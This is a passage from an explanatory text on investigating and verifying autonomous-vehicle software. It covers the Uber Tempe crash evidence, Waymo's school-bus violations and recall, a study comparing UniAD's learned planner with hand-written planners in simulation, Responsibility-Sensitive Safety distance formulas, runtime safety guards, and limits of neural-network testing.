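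Investigators also need the exact version of the software, which the NTSB recorded as 2018.071.3p1 for the Uber car. When the software includes trained networks, a version number is useful only if the company has kept that version's weights, because a retrained network may label the same scene differently.

Engineers with the right weights and the original sensor data can rerun the event, then remove the bicycle from the data or change the lighting and see whether the label still changes. Uber supplied a playback of the recorded data, which NTSB used to build its timeline. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, from September 2018. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. This is weaker evidence than a rerun of the original software with one thing altered, because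 Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed several parts of the system. The result therefore does not show which change would have saved her.

Training records could help explain the system's labels. Investigators would want to know how many examples showed people pushing bicycles, how many of those were at night or away from crossings, and whether annotators had labelled the people as pedestrians or cyclists. If there were hardly any such examples, that may be the cause, and engineers could test this by adding more and retraining. None of the NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash concerns the training data.

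Companies hold nearly all of this evidence, so investigators depend on their cooperation. The NTSB's technical report on the crash, *Vehicle Automation Report*, lists one NTSB investigator, a chief of staff from Uber and a technical adviser from Volvo in the group responsible for it. Such arrangements give investigators access to people who understand the system, but in this case Uber also helped document the failure of its own product.

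In 2011 the Department of Transportation was considering a rule to require event data recorders in all passenger cars. These devices store basic measurements, such as speed and braking, from around the time of a crash. These measurements would have helped in the Toyota dispute but would not show how a neural network had classified a pedestrian.

In the American cases of 2025 and 2026, investigators and courts still had to obtain the rest case by case. NHTSA asked Tesla for much of this evidence, but such a request covers only the cars under investigation and cannot recover data that nobody kept. The public sees Tesla's crash reports only in redacted form.

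Private lawsuits can also force disclosure, though not reliably. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Miami in 2025, Tesla said it could not find data that its car had recorded around the time of a fatal crash in 2019. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer.

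## Waymo and the Austin school buses: violations after a software fix

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Austin school district's police gave Waymo 25 tickets between August 2025 and early March 2026 for breaking this rule. The cars had nobody at the wheel, and some violations came after Waymo updated the software to prevent them. Cameras on the buses recorded what the cars did, but the public record explains only some of the violations.

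### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the bus's left side. A local television station broadcast a video, and on 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013. The agency had only this one report, but it thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

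Waymo's engineers were already looking into a rise in such cases. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin district that updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied by letter on 20 November that the district had documented 19 violations, five of them since that assurance. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the letter as saying that one car passed the bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road.

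The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office sent an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether Waymo would stop driving at those times and whether it would file a recall for the fix. On 1 December, after a 20th citation, the district released its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo announced a recall four days later and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

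### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had existed for some time without causing this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, in a version released on 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

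A simplified rule shows how this can happen (the code is an illustration, not Waymo's):

```
if p_bus_wants_to_go > 0.5: drive on
else:                       wait
```

The car waits if the old prediction software puts the probability at 0.2, but drives past the bus if the new version puts it at 0.6 for the same scene, although nobody has edited either line. The filing does not specify which parts involved were trained networks and which were written rules.

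Waymo described the remedy as a change of priorities. Staying put for a bus with active signals now comes before getting out of the way:

```
if bus_signals_on:            wait
elif p_bus_wants_to_go > 0.5: drive on
```

This version no longer depends on the prediction while the signals are on, but it does depend on the car recognising them.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so the explanation does not cover at least eight of them. It also fits poorly with the earliest cases in Atlanta. Schools there had reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but Waymo did not release the software version it blames until August.

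In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman also objected that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down. He added that a waiting car has no reason to make room for a bus, because the bus cannot leave until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals. This shows that the decision was bad, but the software could still have made it for the reason Waymo gave. The cars that did not visibly slow down are harder to reconcile with the filing, which covers only vehicles that were "stopped or stopping".

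### More violations after the update

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's bus service, said another two or three violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24 violations.

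Waymo said it was reviewing what it had learned about light patterns, but did not say when a new software version based on the recordings reached the cars.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". He contrasted them with human drivers, about 98 per cent of whom did not receive a second ticket in the first half of the school year. Waymo paid every ticket on time, but paying a fine does not itself change the weights in the driving software.

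### The remote worker who answered "No"

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the violation using video and other evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, picking up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

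Six vehicles, five of them driven by people, passed the bus illegally. The Waymo car had done better than any of the human drivers until it received the wrong answer.

This does not clear Waymo's system, because Waymo employs or contracts its remote workers and decides how much authority their answers have. In the simplified rule above, a "No" would set `bus_signals_on` to false, so having the priorities in the correct order would no longer help. Waymo could instead require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stationary while its own sensors detect flashing lights. The preliminary report does not describe what the worker could see or the software's level of confidence, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

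The case also shows a limit to what anyone can learn by reading the software. Someone with all of Waymo's code and weights could work out when a car sends a request for help and what it does with each reply, but not which reply it would get, because that came from a person more than a thousand miles away.

A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked when the car or a remote worker may decide to pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo changes the remote workers' interface. It also asked for a short explanation of every decision that led to a possible violation. If video was not enough to fully explain the car's behaviour, it asked Waymo to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced that behaviour.

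Two days after the Oltorf Street case, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB has not published a cause for that incident.

### What the different counts measure

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy date, according to text quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, but the query can lead it to demand another recall.

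News reports give different totals for the violations, mostly because the reports date from different months. Education Week (2026) reported that the count in Atlanta had risen to nine by late January.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Violations in Austin this school year | District letter, cited by Topka |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | Citations in Austin | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
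| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Violations in Austin | School Transportation News |
| Early March 2026 | 25 | Tickets in Austin since August | The Texas Tribune |
| December 2025 | 6 | Violations in Atlanta since May | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Late January 2026 | 9 | Violations in Atlanta since May | Education Week |

In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) still reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Both figures were almost a year old.

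In these public counts, fewer than half of the violations came after the software update, but NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted did. Of Austin's 25 tickets, 19 were for violations up to 20 November 2025 and six for later ones. Even if all five of the violations after Waymo's assurance had happened between 18 and 20 November, only 11 of the 25 would fall after the update. Adding Atlanta's cases, three of which came after the update, makes it 14 of 34. NHTSA must therefore have counted a different set of incidents, perhaps including some that Waymo reported but police did not ticket. The agency keeps its total confidential and lists only eight citations from the Austin district separately, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

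The number of vehicles also changed. NHTSA gave a rough estimate of 2,000 when it opened the first inquiry. Waymo recalled 3,067, its own count of the cars that had run the faulty versions. The new query covers 2,895. Waymo may have retired the other 172 since the recall, but neither the company nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference.

### From one sentence of law to a driving decision

A person can learn the school-bus rule in a minute. A driving stack has to turn it into several judgements.

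The car must first recognise that the signals are on. The lights flash, so a single camera frame may show them dark, and the software has to compare frames over time. The lights' patterns and positions also vary between buses. There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars had trouble recognising the signals. On 12 January the car prompted a person to say whether the signals were active, and Waymo told a Senate hearing that it was collecting data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", The Verge (2026) reported. This trouble could also explain the cars that never slowed, but outside video cannot show whether a car failed to detect the lights or detected them and planned badly.

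Another vehicle, or the bus itself, can hide the signals. Stop arms are on the driver's side, so the car in Atlanta, which approached from the right, may not have been able to see one, although that bus also had an arm extended at the front. On Oltorf Street, three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus. None of the investigators has named a blocked view as a cause.

Then the car has to stay where it is. At an ordinary stop sign a driver stops, checks and goes. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars treated the bus in the same way. Staying stopped is difficult for software that keeps reconsidering its plan. Suppose it does so ten times a second during a 30-second stop, and each time has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go. If the errors are independent, the chance of leaving too early is

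```
1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26
```

or about one in four. Both the error rate and the assumption of independence are invented for illustration, and engineers can reduce the problem by making the car remember why it stopped. Waymo's own account of the 12 citations directly supports this kind of failure, since the cars slowed or stopped and then set off again too soon.

Finally, the software must decide when the stop is over. A child may still be crossing after the bus driver switches off the lights and folds in the arm. If the car loses sight of the signals, the software must also work out whether they are off or hidden. In its filing, Waymo confirms that cars left before the signals had ended, but attributes this to the feature for priority vehicles rather than to misreading the end of the stop.

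Koopman suspected a deeper cause and speculated that Waymo had recently made a large change toward end-to-end learning. He had predicted that this approach would handle ordinary driving better but make mistakes in rare situations with special rules harder to correct. The recall filing confirms a much narrower change, made to prediction in August. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman cautioned that nobody outside Waymo yet knew which of the possible causes had contributed.

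### Waymo's record against Koopman's comparison

No Waymo car hit anyone in the school-bus incidents, which is part of the company's defence. Waymo also said in November 2026 that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The claim about citations is somewhat credible for Austin because all 519 of the city's school buses have cameras, so violations there should be noticed fairly soon. However, schools were closed for part of that time, and outsiders have not confirmed the claim for other cities.

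Waymo also cites its overall safety record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. Koopman answered that a driver with a good record still has to stop for school buses. The two claims are compatible, because a fleet can injure fewer people per mile and still handle one dangerous situation worse than an ordinary driver.

How Waymo compares with human drivers here is less clear than Koopman suggested. He divided 24 violations by roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin, which gives 12 per cent, and compared this with about 1 per cent for cars with human drivers. But a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. Waymo's fleet, which NHTSA estimated at 2,000 vehicles, drives two million miles a week. That is 1,000 miles per car, several times what most private cars cover. Adjusting for this would narrow the gap, though perhaps not close it.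 Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

In December 2025 Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall filing gives neither that rate nor the rate for Waymo's cars.

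Koopman wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as a situation its cars could not handle until it had shown that they could. Until then, it could avoid the published bus stops at the scheduled times, for example, or put safety drivers in the cars. Under the district's own proposal, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours.

### A recall with no part to replace

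In recall 25E084, both the defect and the remedy were versions of software rather than parts a mechanic could inspect. Waymo owned every car, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to instruct, and it had finished the work more than three weeks before filing. The recall still put Waymo's explanation, the versions concerned and a completion date on the public record. NHTSA is now using that date to separate incidents before the remedy from those after it.

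The remedy itself is harder to test. The filing describes the change of priorities in one sentence and adds that the same release contained "other enhancements to behavior around school buses", so outsiders could not tell which change was responsible if violations fell. If violations continued, the priority fix might still have worked as intended while a different fault remained, such as poor recognition or a wrong answer from a remote worker.

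Waymo sent another remedy to all its driverless cars in June 2026, so the query concerns a version the cars had stopped using months earlier. Waymo told the press it supported further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that its maker keeps updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Waymo handled two other recalls in 2026 differently. On 20 April an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It slowed down but still drove into the water. That same day Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Engineers can check a list of closed roads line by line. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the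 final remedy when it filed in May.

The other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned motorway construction zones. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times. The company restricted motorway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began sending out new software on 16 June and returned to the motorways from 25 June. It said the cars had wrongly prioritised other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the fault could have been in the planner, perception or both.

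In both cases Waymo limited where its cars could drive while it worked on the software. Koopman and the Austin district had asked for something close to this around school buses, but there Waymo kept driving and relied on updates.

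## Hand-written planners and safety rules against a learned planner

In the Austin school-bus cases, nobody outside Waymo could tell whether the cars had missed the flashing lights or had recognised them and planned badly. In November 2026 Andreas Look, a researcher at Coburg University of Applied Sciences in Germany, separated some of these perception and planning errors in a research system. Look left the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end network, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones in turn, testing each in a simulator. Nine of them drove better than the learned planner.

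### UniAD, from images to a path

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced UniAD. Their paper won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, although they had tested the network only in open loop, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out. UniAD handles each set of camera images in six steps:

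1. It combines the images from six cameras into one grid that represents the surroundings from above.
2. A tracking part detects other road users and follows each of them over time.
3. A mapping part marks lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
4. A motion part forecasts several possible paths for each road user, allowing for the way they affect one another.
5. An occupancy part predicts which cells of the grid will be full at each coming moment.
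6. The planner takes a navigation command (left, right or straight on) and puts out waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next three seconds.

The parts pass embeddings to each other, but most of them also produce output that people can inspect. Hu and colleagues first trained only the tracking and mapping parts, then trained the whole network together.

Even UniAD does not leave the final path entirely to trained weights. Before the car uses the waypoints, a hand-written routine shifts them to make this sum as small as possible:

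```
a × distance from the learned path + b × closeness to cells predicted to be full
```

In open-loop tests, this step cut the collision rate of planned paths three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, but moved the paths slightly further from the human driver's. *Look* kept this routine on, so the learned planner in the experiment already had some help from hand-written code.

### A textbook planner, step by step

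Each of Look's sixteen planners combines one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of deciding how to drive along it. They all use UniAD's detections of road users, its forecasts and its drivable area, along with the car's own motion and the navigation command. They have no detailed map and cannot use the embeddings, so they have less information than UniAD's planner. Both they and UniAD's planner send six waypoints, half a second apart, to the same steering and speed controller.

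The best of the sixteen finds its path with hybrid A\*, a search method that Dmitri Dolgov, now at Waymo, helped to develop. It then refines the movement by optimisation:

1. **Route.** The program draws possible curves from the car and keeps those that turn as the command requires. It picks the curve that stays on the predicted drivable area longest, and sets a goal on it just beyond what the car can reach in three seconds.
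2. **Obstacles.** Standing road users become blocked areas. A stopped vehicle straight ahead in the lane may only be waiting in traffic, so the program leaves it to step 4, along with everything that moves.
3. **Search.** Hybrid A\* joins up short arcs that the car could actually steer and discards any on which the car's outline would touch an obstacle. It extends the most promising chain of arcs first, judging by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost to the goal.
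4. **Optimisation.** A solver adjusts steering and acceleration over the next three seconds to reduce a total of penalties for discomfort, wrong speed, distance from the path, closeness to others and leaving the drivable area. It compares the car's position at each moment with the forecast positions of other road users at the same moment.
5. **Choice.** A solver of this kind can get stuck on a poor answer, so it starts from several guesses: the path itself, copies shifted to the left and right, and braking. The program keeps the cheapest result without a collision.

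In an invented example, a planner gives passing a parked van 4 penalty points for discomfort and 1 for lost speed, and gives stopping behind it 2 for discomfort and 9 for lost speed. It passes the van because that totals 5 points and stopping totals 11. An engineer who thinks it should have stopped can see that the penalty for lost speed made it pass.

### Driving in HUGSIM

Look ran the main test in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator described by Zhou, Lin and colleagues in *HUGSIM* (2024). The simulator uses scenes rebuilt from recordings of real drives as millions of small coloured blobs in three-dimensional space. It can then draw what the cameras would see if the car left the recorded path.

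The simulator adds cars that stand still, drive along, approach the test car, cross its path or deliberately steer at it. An attacking car predicts the test car's path, generates a set of possible paths for itself, and picks one that brings it close to the test car without hitting others. It repeats this as the scene develops. There are 436 scenarios, which *Latent-WAM++* (2026) breaks down into 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme. The easy ones have no added cars, and most of the extreme ones have attackers.

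The driving score for one run is

```
share of route completed × average over time of
    [ no collision × on drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 7 ]
```

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and Look multiplies the result by 100. A car that completes half its route smoothly, without crashing or leaving the road, but spends a fifth of the time too close to a collision, scores 0.5 × (5 × 0.8 + 2) / 7, or about 43 out of 100. *MORE* (2026) explains that the score includes route completion because a car that never moved could otherwise get a high score.

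### What the hand-written planners changed

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and hybrid A\* with optimisation scored 41.8. RRT\*, another search method, scored 41.0 with the same optimisation. The other fourteen planners scored between 26.2 and 35.9, and seven of them did worse than UniAD's. Writing a planner by hand is therefore no advantage in itself. Every hand-written planner collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also got further along their routes.

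The benefit of the best planner depended on what the other cars were doing:

| Added cars | Hybrid A\* with optimisation | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
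| Steering at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's learned planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the hand-written planner hit it in 13. In one scenario, UniAD's perception had detected the car 20 metres ahead, but the learned planner kept going and hit it after four seconds, while the hand-written planner passed it on the left.

The hand-written planner did no better than the learned one against attacking cars, because it avoids the positions that UniAD forecasts for other cars, and UniAD does not forecast that a car will turn towards the test car. In the scenarios where the hand-written planner did worst compared with the learned one, the learned planner drove faster and had already passed when the attacker arrived.

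Look checked whether the hand-written planner did better simply because it was more cautious, since it starts more slowly. Caution alone cannot explain the gain, which was only 4.0 points in the scenarios where the hand-written planner drove much slower than UniAD's planner over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where the two speeds were nearly the same.

The swap also helps to identify which component caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception network, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie in perception, planning or both. Look could have narrowed down the cause by giving the planners the simulator's true positions for every car, but left that to later work.

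### How far the result carries

The experiment covers one learned model from 2023, and only in simulation. HUGSIM's added road users are all cars, so the test shows little about pedestrians or cyclists. Its score does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that tends to steer around obstacles. Many scenarios are variants of the same scenes, so the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

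Newer learned models can score higher. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop together with the car's own actions. The network scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, by Look's calculation. Its lead comes from the easy and medium scenarios, but the best hand-written planner scored higher in the hard ones, at 34.8 to 30.6.

In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.548, or 54.8 on Look's scale. Their planner learned by self-play, like Gigaflow's, and they then trained a second network to drive the same way from camera images. They adapted this network to the simulator with 300,000 images from HUGSIM and gave it the end point of the recorded route as its goal, so the comparison is only rough. Not every new model does better. *Latent-WAM++* reports 30.1 for its own network, which had no training in HUGSIM, though the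 paper averages the scenarios differently.

Look also tested the planners in nuPlan, where they received a map and the true positions of other road users. The best hand-written planner there was a different one, which samples many smooth paths around the route and picks the one it rates best. On a set of difficult scenes with reacting traffic, it scored 79.3, while a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 69.2. With an added refinement step that uses written rules, Diffusion Planner scored 82.0. This suggests that rules are more useful combined with a learned planner than in place of one.

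### What engineers can trace

Engineers can trace a hand-written planner's choice to a blocked cell, a forecast or a penalty, but they cannot do this with the planner inside UniAD, where the choice comes from the weights. A computer can tune a hand-written planner's numbers too. Look set its penalties and safety margins by random search on 120 recorded scenes. But each number belongs to a named penalty or distance, so a person can work out what raising it would do in a given scene.

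Engineers can trace a hand-written planner's decision back only as far as the perception network's output. Zhou and colleagues found that UniAD and two other networks kept predicting drivable road ahead even when there was none, probably because their training recordings hardly ever showed a blocked road. Hybrid A\* would treat that imaginary road as free space. Look's planner also left its route in turns more often than UniAD's did, because the predicted road area often lacked the branch it needed. An engineer can trace the wrong turn to the missing cells, but the reason the network left them out lies in its weights.

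### A safe following distance as a formula

Developers can also keep the learned planner and constrain it with written rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a well-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though no car can avoid every crash, since others may box it in and drive into it.

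For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)
```

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b_min* or harder. The front car brakes at *b_max* at most.

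Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², gentlest braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s²:

- In half a second the rear car covers 10 metres, plus 0.375 because it is accelerating. It is now travelling at 21.5 metres per second.
- Braking gently from that speed takes 21.5² / 8, or 57.8 metres.
- The front car, braking hard, stops within 20² / 16, or 25 metres.

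The safe gap is 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it will never hit the front car considers each such episode in turn. Each begins when the gap is only just safe, and the formula guarantees that the response is enough to prevent a collision from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved such distances safe in a formal model, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

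The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rates. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 48 metres, and at 43 it could crash while obeying the rule. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would increase the gap to 68 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this assumption would prevent normal traffic. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, 24 metres is enough. The researchers wanted regulators to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

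The formula doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a developer can use it to check a neural network's proposals. The check still requires the distance to the car in front and that car's speed.

### A guard with five rules

The runtime guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built around the TransFuser v6 network uses a stopping distance of this kind for its main rule, which covers obstacles on the planned path. Its red-light rule starts from the highest speed at which the car can still stop before the line:

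```
v_stop = √(2 × braking × distance)
limit  = (v_stop − current speed) / comfort value
```

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s, 10 metres before the line, and the guard uses a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a comfort value of 5 (both invented). Then *v_stop* is 8.9 m/s and the limit is −0.61, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the network outputs light throttle, the guard replaces it with 61 per cent braking and leaves the steering unchanged. Anyone with the scene data can recalculate that decision.

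The researchers tested the guard in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the share of successful drives rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent on the unfamiliar routes and fell from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent on the familiar ones. That fall is small enough to be chance, particularly as the unguarded results came from a public leaderboard and not from the team's own runs. In a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, success fell more clearly, from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent.

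Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent. But the car violated the minimum speed on 92.0 per cent of routes, up from 72.3 per cent, and more drives ran out of time.

### Does a guard make the car's limits readable?

A developer might argue that nobody needs to read the planner's weights if a readable guard limits what the planner can do. This is partly right, because anyone who reads the five rules can tell that the car will brake for any red light the software recognises, whatever the network proposes.

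Recognition still depends on learned perception. The red-light limit varies with the software's confidence that the light is red, so at low confidence the car slows only a little. In Tempe, a rule about pedestrians would have had no effect, because Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this weakness with a second check that uses radar to react to any solid object, whatever its class. In one test, the guard stopped the car before a painted wall that the network had mistaken for open road.

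What the obstacle rule forbids also depends on the learned planner it is supposed to check. The guard counts an object as a threat only if it lies within a corridor close around the planned path. When the planner seems to be steering around the object, the guard narrows the corridor so as not to block the manoeuvre. These choices are sensible, because a guard that braked for every parked car beside the road would be useless.

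Results from the same benchmark show how much accurate information helps written rules. A version of PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner that reads the true state of the simulator, succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar routes. Information alone does not explain this success, since a learned planner with similar access succeeded on only 58.0 per cent.

A guard can also block a manoeuvre that the car needs. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard only limits steering and speed, and cannot suggest another path. When the network steered into the oncoming lane in one test, no permitted command was left, so the guard stopped the car. The benchmark recorded a delay instead of a collision, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane is still in danger. Slowing down would probably not have helped against HUGSIM's attackers either, because the faster planner's speed sometimes let it escape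 them.

The safety check in *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) chooses among several possible paths. It slightly varies the direction, speed and position of the network's preferred path, adds the network's second and third choices, and selects the path that scores best for safety. Sural and Rajkumar also added safety penalties to the training. In 12,146 test scenes, complete failures, such as a planned collision or leaving the road, fell from 653 to 340. The published totals do not separate the effects of the check and the training, and the check relies on predicted positions of other road users. Guan and colleagues still list safety assurance while driving among the field's open problems.

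### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses its own validation layer to check every proposed path at runtime, and presents this as its answer to the black-box problem of purely end-to-end driving. The company calls the layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

However, this layer also uses AI. Waymo writes that the layer's techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A limit on cornering speed can be a written formula, but judging whether a path breaks traffic law may require a trained network. Waymo does not specify which parts are formulas and which are trained networks, so outsiders cannot read the car's limits from its description.

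A learned check can still make a car safer. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the planner proposes a dangerous path in one situation out of 10,000 and the check misses one in 100 of those paths. A dangerous path then gets past the check in only one situation in a million. But the benefit is much smaller if the planner and the check tend to fail in the same situations, for example because neither has recognised a hazard.

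A safety layer also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote into it. The five rules around TransFuser contain nothing about school buses, closed lanes or giving way to an ambulance. Waymo's layer is meant to cover traffic law more broadly. If it was already in the cars in autumn 2025, it let through paths that broke Texas law on stopped school buses. The layer may have had no suitable rule for buses, or it may have applied the right rule to wrong information, as would happen if a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

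## Proving and explaining what a trained network does

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that have run in at least one test. If no test has run the lines that handle a failed brake sensor, the testers know what to test next. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because its program does the same multiplications and additions for every image. A test with one photograph of an empty road can run every line without showing what the car does when a child is standing there.

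In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code of every network they studied, but activated at most 34 per cent of the units. Their software took several networks trained for the same task and altered an image step by step until the networks disagreed and an unused unit became active. If two networks steer in opposite directions on the same image, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. TechRadar's *Test system finds thousands of errors in driverless car software* gives the example of cars that would have hit guard rails.

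The errors were real, but neuron coverage was a poor guide to finding them. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated sets of test images with higher coverage. These sets tended to reveal fewer faults, and the images looked less natural.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. The mathematician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

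No checker can always tell whether a driving program will ever output "accelerate". If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any other program ever finishes, by removing that program's outputs, adding a last line that outputs "accelerate" and checking the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

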